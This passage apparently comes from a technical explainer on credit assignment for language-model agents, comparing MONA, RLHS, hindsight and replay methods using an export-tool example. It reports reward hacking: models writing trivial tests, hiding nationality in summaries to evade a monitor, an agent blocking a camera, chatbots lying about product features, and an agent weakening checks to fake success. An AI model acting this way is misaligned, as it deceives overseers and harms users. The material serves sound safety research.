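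MONA credit for step t = r(t) + approval(t)

The approval must not depend on what the action leads to, so that a fake success at step 20 adds nothing to the credit for steps 1 to 19. The agent then has no reason to weaken a check at step 3 unless the overseer approves of that step at the time. It can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the overseer's forecasts equal the average return an optimal policy would go on to earn. If the forecasts come from an expert's average returns, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The method targets hacking, but it would also remove the effect of luck in later steps. An overseer who knew the export tools' success rates would give 0.9 to a call to A and 0.6 to a call to B, whatever happened afterwards.

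Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the two language-model tasks, both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

- **Programming.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a task and then a program, which had to pass those tests. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and wrong programs that passed them. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate tests. The researchers had told the model to start as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.
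- **Loans.** The model summarised an application and then made a decision from its summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, and income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The best average score without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training exceeded this because the model signalled nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor did not catch. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.
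- **A grid world.** An agent was meant to push one box into a hole but could block a camera and push in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the original data for neural-network agents. Ordinary training produced the hack in 91.5% of runs. MONA with ideal approval produced no hacks and the intended behaviour in 99.9% of runs.

A further experiment with the loan task showed why the approval must be a forecast. A frozen copy of the model completed each task, and its score served as the approval for the summary. The hacking returned, as the trained model learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy.

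MONA does not stop hacks that take only one step, such as a flattering reply, and an agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that its current action is useful. It also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players initially thought was a blunder. They thought developers could still detect and correct hacking in the systems of early 2025, so they did not recommend using MONA on those systems.

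Ideal approval is rarely available, so Heath replaced it with small models trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or the hack. With the best of these models, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of runs. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything may also fail to hack. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once.

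### RLHS: judge after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that forecasts are themselves a target for manipulation. When people rate an assistant's advice immediately, they have to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation therefore postpones the rating:

1. A real or simulated user reads the advice and decides what to do.
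2. A language model simulates the consequence, such as whether the product the user bought meets their needs.
3. An evaluator sees the consequence and then compares the advice with an alternative.
4. Training makes the preferred advice more probable.

The simulation does not rely on what the assistant told the user, so a false promise about a product cannot improve the simulated result. Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even if the simulator makes mistakes. But an assistant might exploit a consistent mistake, for example by steering users towards a brand that the simulator overrates.

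The method was tested with chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the user had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. During training, a larger language model played the user, the evaluator and the simulator. When chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero, and the chatbots falsely claimed that products had required features. When they were trained with simulated consequences, both satisfaction and true utility improved.

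Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in each way and rate them on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training | Rating before the consequence | Rating after it | True utility | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated consequences | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. Training with simulated consequences also helped on questions unrelated to shopping. On one group of tests for made-up facts, the model trained this way averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the model trained on immediate ratings. The chatbots in the human study used replies written in advance, and each purchase had one simple consequence. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need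 more elaborate simulations.

### When each method is right

Farquhar and colleagues respond that RLHS addresses flattery, which is a one-step problem, and that rewarding consequences can encourage multi-step hacks. They think it is safer for future systems to rely on forecasts and to deal with flattery by helping overseers judge individual steps better.

The experiments conflict less than the arguments do, because their setups differed. In the shopping task, the chatbot could not change a product's features, and the score measured what the designers wanted. In the loan task, the score rewarded the use of nationality, and the frozen copy made its decision from the agent's summary. Judging with the consequence in view exposed false promises in the shopping task, but in the loan task it rewarded a bad plan because the plan worked.

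RLHS therefore suits tasks whose consequences the developer can check or simulate independently of the agent, with a measure that includes the important harms. The shopping task involved no luck, because a product either had the required feature or lacked it. In the export-tool example, a good call to A would look bad in 10% of single simulated runs, and an evaluator with outcome bias would then rate it lower. Averaging many simulations would reduce this problem if the simulator's success rates were accurate.

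MONA is the better choice when an agent could corrupt the result over several steps but an overseer can judge each step. The overseer must forecast well enough to teach the task, and the developer must accept a possible loss of performance. An overseer who is easily swayed by appearances would bring back the problem RLHS was designed to solve.

Neither method is reliable if the overseer cannot tell whether a step is useful and the only evidence of success comes from the agent. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. For an agent that writes a whole program in one step, this could mean approving each function before the agent writes the next.

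## Ways to separate skill from luck, and what they cost

Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate how much an action helped without basing the estimate entirely on one lucky or unlucky result. The simplest needs a forecast of success. Others need an accurate estimate of which actions usually precede success, or an environment that developers can restart in the middle of a run.

### Comparing forecasts before and after a choice

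Suppose someone forecasts the chance of success before the agent acts, again once it has chosen an action, and a third time after the environment has responded. The first change in the forecast measures the choice and the second measures the draw. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, prove that these changes account for the whole return. They treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player, which they call nature. Without discounting, the result is

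return = forecast at the start + effects of the agent's choices + effects of nature's draws

The effect of a choice is its advantage. The table applies this to an agent that calls each export tool half the time.

| What happens | Starting forecast | Effect of the choice | Effect of the draw | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 0.75 | +0.15 | +0.10 | 1 |
| A fails (Monday) | 0.75 | +0.15 | −0.90 | 0 |
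| B succeeds (Tuesday) | 0.75 | −0.15 | +0.40 | 1 |
| B fails | 0.75 | −0.15 | −0.60 | 0 |

If training uses only the effect of the choice, calling A gets +0.15 credit on Monday, the same as on a day when the export worked. A useless folder listing gets no credit because it leaves the forecast unchanged, so training can't reinforce it by chance.

Many methods skip the middle forecast and compare only the situations before and after a step. Monday's call to A then scores 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, which includes the bad draw. The shortcut is exact only when the environment involves no chance, but it does keep luck in later steps from changing an earlier step's score. If an export succeeds at step 5 and a network failure ruins the upload at step 8, the forecast drops at step 8, and step 5 keeps its credit.

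The hard part is getting the forecasts. One way is to sample several continuations from every situation the agent reaches. With 8 runs of 50 steps and 7 extra continuations from each new situation, a single task needs more than 2,700 continuations. *Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this extra sampling by merging runs of the same task into a graph. Situations that match exactly, or whose text is similar enough, become one node. The method then passes the final results backwards through the graph, so that each node's forecast averages over the ways runs continued from it. The credit for a step is the difference between the forecasts before and after it.

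Yao and colleagues report consistent gains over group-relative training. They also prove that their credit estimates have a lower expected error, but the proof assumes accurate forecasts and an environment without chance. The graph helps only where runs reach the same situation. If eight runs share only their starting point, each later situation has one known continuation, and its forecast is that run's discounted result. The first step then receives all the credit or blame for the run.

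Errors in a forecast do not average out. A forecast that predicts only whether the export works will still favour the third tool, which occasionally corrupts the database. If a model bases its forecasts on the agent's log, the agent can raise them by making the log look better, as with MONA's overseer.

### Asking which action the outcome points to

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reverse the usual question. Instead of asking what an action will lead to, they ask how probable the action was, given what happened:

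relevance = P(action | outcome) / P(action)

The denominator is the policy's own probability of choosing the action. A relevance of 1 means the outcome carries no information about the action, so the action gets no credit for it. If only success is rewarded, each successful run credits every available action, including those the agent did not take, with that action's relevance minus 1.

The agent chose each tool half the time, but 60% of the successful exports used A and 40% used B. A's relevance to success is therefore 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and B's is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Every successful run moves the policy towards A by 0.2 and away from B by 0.2, including Tuesday's run, in which the agent called B. Failed runs receive no reward and don't change the policy. Since 75% of runs succeed, the average credit is 0.75 × 0.2 = +0.15 for A and −0.15 for B, which matches their true advantages.

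This result depends on knowing the 60% and 40%. A learner with data from only Monday and Tuesday would estimate that every success comes from B. It would give B a relevance of 2 and a credit of +1, the same mistake that group-relative training makes. Hindsight uses the evidence from many runs more efficiently, but it still needs that evidence.

The estimate must also keep up with the policy. Suppose training has raised the agent's use of A from 50% to 80%. A now accounts for about 86% of successes, so its relevance should be 1.07. If the learner still uses the old figure of 60%, it calculates 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and starts to discourage the better tool. Schubert (2022) found in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* that this lag was the method's main practical weakness. With a perfect hindsight estimate, the method significantly outperformed the standard one on all of his small test tasks, but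 an estimate learned alongside the policy did not keep up well. Building the current policy's probabilities into the estimate helped.

### Hindsight that does not reveal the action

Training can also use hindsight to adjust the baseline, the number it subtracts from the return before giving credit. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with Alice, a beginner who plays football with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. Alice expected a 50% chance of winning, so with an ordinary baseline the victory reinforces her mistakes. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill would have predicted a win, so Alice's credit falls to nearly zero.

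Including Megan's skill is fair because nothing Alice did affected it. Mesnard and colleagues prove more generally that a baseline can use information from the future without biasing the update if that information is independent of the action, given the situation in which the agent acted. The squared credit is then, on average, no larger than with an ordinary baseline, so the update is usually less noisy.

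In the earlier example, a server outage stops both tools on 20% of days. An agent that uses both equally succeeds in 60% of runs, so an ordinary baseline of 0.6 gives a credit of −0.6 to whichever tool it called during an outage. A baseline that accounts for outages is 0 on those days and 0.75 on the others, so a call during an outage gets a credit of 0. Tool A's average credit stays at +0.12, while the average squared credit falls from 0.24 to 0.15.

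Suppose that only B's log reports outages. The report then reveals which tool the agent called, which breaks the condition. Credit is adjusted for outages when the agent calls B but not when it calls A, so A's average credit falls to +0.05. If B worked 80% of the time on ordinary days, A's credit would be −0.04, and training would favour B even though it is the worse tool. Conditioning on the result itself would be worse still, because the baseline would always equal the return and no action would earn credit.

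Mesnard and colleagues suggest using information that the action could not have influenced, such as the weather or another player's moves, and either choosing it by hand or training a model to extract it. Choosing by hand requires someone to know which information qualifies, and extracting it requires an accurate model. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes luck under this kind of baseline as everything outside the agent's control at that moment, including the agent's own later actions.

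Developers can also run an extra attempt to get an independent baseline. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), one language model, the Thinker, assists another, the Solver. The Solver also attempts the task alone, and the Thinker's credit is the difference between the two results. The solo attempt is a valid baseline because it does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. It accounts for the difficulty of the task, but luck still affects each attempt separately.

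### HCAPO, a version for language-model agents

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* introduces HCAPO (Hindsight Credit Assignment Policy Optimization), which adapts the relevance ratio to text actions in three steps.

1. After a run, the language model calculates how probable each of its actions is with the final outcome added to the prompt. It writes no new text, so scoring takes only about 8.3% of training time.
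2. The method divides each score by the average score in that run, limits extreme values and multiplies the result by the discounted return.
3. It compares these numbers across the group of runs and adds the result to the ordinary group-relative credit. In successful runs, it sets any negative correction to zero.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, success rose from 77.6% under group-relative training to 91.4% in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and from 66.1% to 73.8% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The average WebShop run also fell from 7.8 steps to about 5.8. The figures for group-relative training came from earlier papers. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) cites later results for group-relative training of the same model, 83.3% in ALFWorld and 75.0% in WebShop. Compared with those results, the gain in ALFWorld is only about 8 points and there is no gain in WebShop.

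The second step departs from the original theory by dividing by an average over other steps, whereas Harutyunyan and colleagues divide by the probability of the action before the outcome was known. Suppose the average hindsight score in a run is 0.6. A routine click on "buy" has a probability of 0.95 with or without the outcome, so its true relevance is 1, but HCAPO gives it 0.95 / 0.6 = 1.58 before limiting. An unusual search that found the right product has a probability of 0.2 beforehand and 0.5 in hindsight. Its true relevance is 2.5, but HCAPO gives it 0.83, so the search gets less credit than the routine click.

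HCAPO does little about luck in the result. A failed run's return of zero stays zero whatever the hindsight scores are, so the scores cannot distinguish Monday's sound decision from a bad one. On Tuesday, the lucky call to B keeps all its ordinary credit because HCAPO does not allow negative corrections. HCAPO can, however, give more credit to some steps of a successful run than to others, which may weaken superstitious habits.

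### Does hindsight improve training?

In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) tested the hindsight information separately from the rest of the method by continuing to train two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter household agent. One copy received hindsight credit similar to HCAPO's. The other used the same calculation, but its scoring prompt contained a notice that the outcome and next observation were unavailable.

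Before the extra training, both copies solved 77 of 128 test tasks. After three updates, the copy with hindsight solved 72 and the other solved 70. After six, the copy with hindsight solved 70 and the other solved 72, a difference of −1.56 percentage points with a 95% interval of about −10 to +7. Hindsight also had little opportunity to help, because all runs had the same reward in 89 of the 96 groups that the copy with hindsight trained on. The test was too short and too small to show whether hindsight is useful.

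Chakrabarti and Indurthi trained for longer. They started from GiGPO, which compares steps taken from the same situation, and added different forms of hindsight. The table shows their WebShop results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Credit for each step | Successful purchases |
|---|---|
| GiGPO, without hindsight | 73.8% |
| Return weighted by the hindsight score | 75.8% |
| Return weighted by the hindsight score relative to the original score | 79.4% |
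| The same relative weighting, but compared with unweighted returns | 60.9% |

Dividing by the original probability seems to matter, as the theory predicts. But the first gain, of 2 points, is smaller than the variation between GiGPO's runs, and the GiGPO result came from another paper. A small inconsistency in the calculation can reduce performance by more than hindsight improves it, as the 60.9% result shows. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their weights as relevance in retrospect, not as measurements of what an action caused.

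*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) reports larger effects in ALFWorld, where a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate peaked at 93.8%. Removing the hindsight comparison between trees of branching runs lowered the success rate by 11.9 points, and removing the comparison between branches of one tree lowered it by 4.0. Each change removed a whole source of step-level credit, so the lack of hindsight may not explain the entire drop.

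These longer comparisons suggest that hindsight can help an agent learn which steps matter. None of them varied how random the environment was, so they don't show that hindsight protects an agent from learning the wrong lesson from luck.

### Skill and Luck

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) introduces a task that tests whether a method can separate skill from luck. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the Skill branch, its last action determines the reward, which is 1 for one choice and 0 for the other. On the Luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of the last action. A good method should therefore give the last action no credit on the Luck branch.

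Of the methods compared, only the ordinary advantage and the paper's own method passed this test. The original hindsight method failed because it conditions on the outcome, and both branches end in the same observation. It therefore can't tell the branches apart, so the last action's relevance on one branch affects the credit it gets on the other.

Their method replaces some of the actions in a run with fresh choices from a comparison policy, keeps everything unaffected by the change the same, and measures how much the return changes. An action's effect may depend on which others have also been replaced, so the method averages over all combinations using the Shapley value, a formula economists developed to divide a joint gain fairly among the people who produced it.

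The average credits below are for an agent that acts at random and serves as its own comparison. In the Skill run, the last action is right. The Luck run is an average over both results of the coin flip.

| Method | First action, Skill | Last action, Skill | First action, Luck | Last action, Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advantage | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual Shapley value | +0.125 | +0.375 | 0 | 0 |

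The ordinary advantage gives the first action no credit because a random agent earns 0.5 on either branch. This is correct for an agent that will keep acting at random. The Shapley value gives the first action some credit because entering the Skill branch made the good last action possible.

Single runs can still mislead. The method reuses the observed result if the agent's situation and action stay the same and draws a new result if either changes. After Tuesday's lucky call to B, a fresh choice would pick B half the time and succeed again, and otherwise pick A, which has a 90% chance of success. The expected success rate of a fresh choice is therefore 0.95, so the credit for B is 1 − 0.95 = +0.05, compared with +0.25 under an ordinary baseline. The credit for Monday's unlucky call to A is −0.30 instead of −0.75. These errors are smaller than the baseline's, and the average credit is still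 +0.15 for A and −0.15 for B.

Drawing a new result assumes that the chance events following different actions are independent. If an outage would have stopped both tools, B would not have had a 60% chance on Monday. Li and colleagues point out that the assumption restricts only how they model the environment, and they prove that the best policy stays the same, but the explanation of a particular run may still be wrong. Credits also depend on the comparison policy. In a small puzzle with a locked door, nearly every step received similar credit when compared with random behaviour, but steps after the door received almost none when compared with a policy that could already navigate.

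In training, the method worked best where chance was strong. Li and colleagues extended the Skill and Luck task to 100 steps, of which at most two mattered, and trained 50 agents under each condition. Without added noise, several older methods did as well or better. When every reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 3, the new method succeeded more often than all of them. It simulated one alternative run for each real one, which doubled the simulation per run, but it needed less than a quarter as many runs. On a second task, it used 16 alternatives per run and no longer needed less simulation in total. Both tasks have few distinct situations, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a language-model agent.

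### Running the step again

Replay measures an action's effect directly, so researchers often treat it as the standard for judging other methods. Haiyue Zhang tested how reliable that standard is, using 172 steps, four from each of 43 runs by a 7-billion-parameter household agent. For each step, the program tried the original action and four alternatives 16 times each, restoring the earlier situation every time and letting the same agent finish the task. The credit for the original action was its success rate minus the average success rate of the alternatives.

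A second set of replays repeated the process with new random seeds, bringing the total to 27,520 continuations. If 16 replays were enough, the two sets should give similar credits. The Pearson correlation between their credits, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.736, but the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.330. A few steps with large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the order of the other steps is mostly chance.

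Sixteen replays are too few to detect small effects. If every action succeeds about half the time, the standard error of the credit is 14 percentage points, so only effects of about 28 points or more stand out. Only 3 of the 172 credits were clearly different from zero. Similarly, He and colleagues could not confirm 190 step effects. Rankings within a single run were more consistent. The two sets ranked steps by importance in the same order in 103 of the 150 pairs where neither set had a tie.

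Replay avoids both hindsight bias and the judge's bias toward polished work, and more replays would reduce the noise. But replay measures an action's effect only for one policy and one set of alternatives.

Zhang also examined whether credit scores can help an agent recover from failure. For each of 30 failed runs, Zhang used a score to pick one of the four steps, then used a first set of replays to find the most successful alternative action at that step. A second set tested that action. Two scores, one based on the policy's own confidence and the other on HCAPO's method, each raised success by 8.54 percentage points over repeating the original action at the same step (adjusted interval 0.6 to 20.6). The two scores led to the same step in 23 of the 30 runs, so their matching results are not independent.

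Much of this gain could come from trying several actions and keeping the best, which would work at many steps. To test whether the scores had found the right step, Zhang applied the same procedure at randomly chosen steps. Steps chosen by the scores did better by only 3.33 points, with an interval of −2.1 to 13.3. Removing the outcome from the HCAPO-style score made no clear difference either. The experiment shows that replay can find a better action, but not that the scores identify the right step to replay.

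### What a written record can't reveal

Developers who can't restart the environment may have to assign credit from logs. In a survey of credit assignment, Chenchen Zhang proves that a log of observations, actions and rewards may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or harmed.

A scheduler might select tool A on half of the days and tool B on the others, for reasons that do not appear in the log, and every export might succeed. In one scenario, B would have failed on the days assigned to A, while either tool would have worked on the other days, so tool A is better by 50 percentage points on average. In another, A would have failed on the days assigned to B, while either tool would have worked on the other days, so tool B is better by 50 points. Both scenarios produce the same log, so a judge that sees only the log can't tell which tool is better, however long the log is.

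The problem arises because something outside the log influences both the action and what each action would achieve. An agent in training avoids this if it samples its actions at random and the log contains everything that influenced their probabilities, because only chance then affects the choice beyond what is logged. The risk returns if the log omits images or stored memories that the agent used, or if it records the actions of people or another system.

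Replay can separate skill from luck only if it restores everything that affects the outcome. Giving a model the same text again does not restore a changed database or an expired login. The survey recommends repeating the same branch unchanged to measure how much results vary on their own.

### Choosing a correction

When an environment is easy to reset, as it is for an agent that edits code in a sandbox, replay gives the most direct evidence. Even then, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points at two standard errors takes about 200 continuations per action if success rates are near 50%. Developers could use a forecast to assign credit in ordinary training and replay a random sample of steps to check it. Random sampling is reasonable because no score in Zhang's experiment was clearly better at choosing which steps to replay.

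Irreversible actions, such as payments or deletions, can't be replayed on the live system. Credit then has to come from a forecast made before the action, based on past records or a simulator. The forecast must include harms too rare to appear in most runs. For example, the third export tool should get a lower forecast even if no recorded run has corrupted the database. If the agent learns from written lessons instead of updated weights, the equivalent is a note about what it knew when it decided.

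Random errors in the results average out over enough runs, and a good forecast reduces the number needed. But if the agent can fake success, replay and hindsight will both reward it for doing so. Suppose an agent weakens a check in half of its runs, and this raises reported success from 50% to 100%. Replay measures a gain of 50 points, and the relevance of weakening the check is 1 / 0.75 = 1.33. More replays would only measure the false gain more precisely. Developers first need either a result that the agent can't alter, as in RLHS, or a competent overseer whose forecasts can serve as the reward instead, as in MONA.
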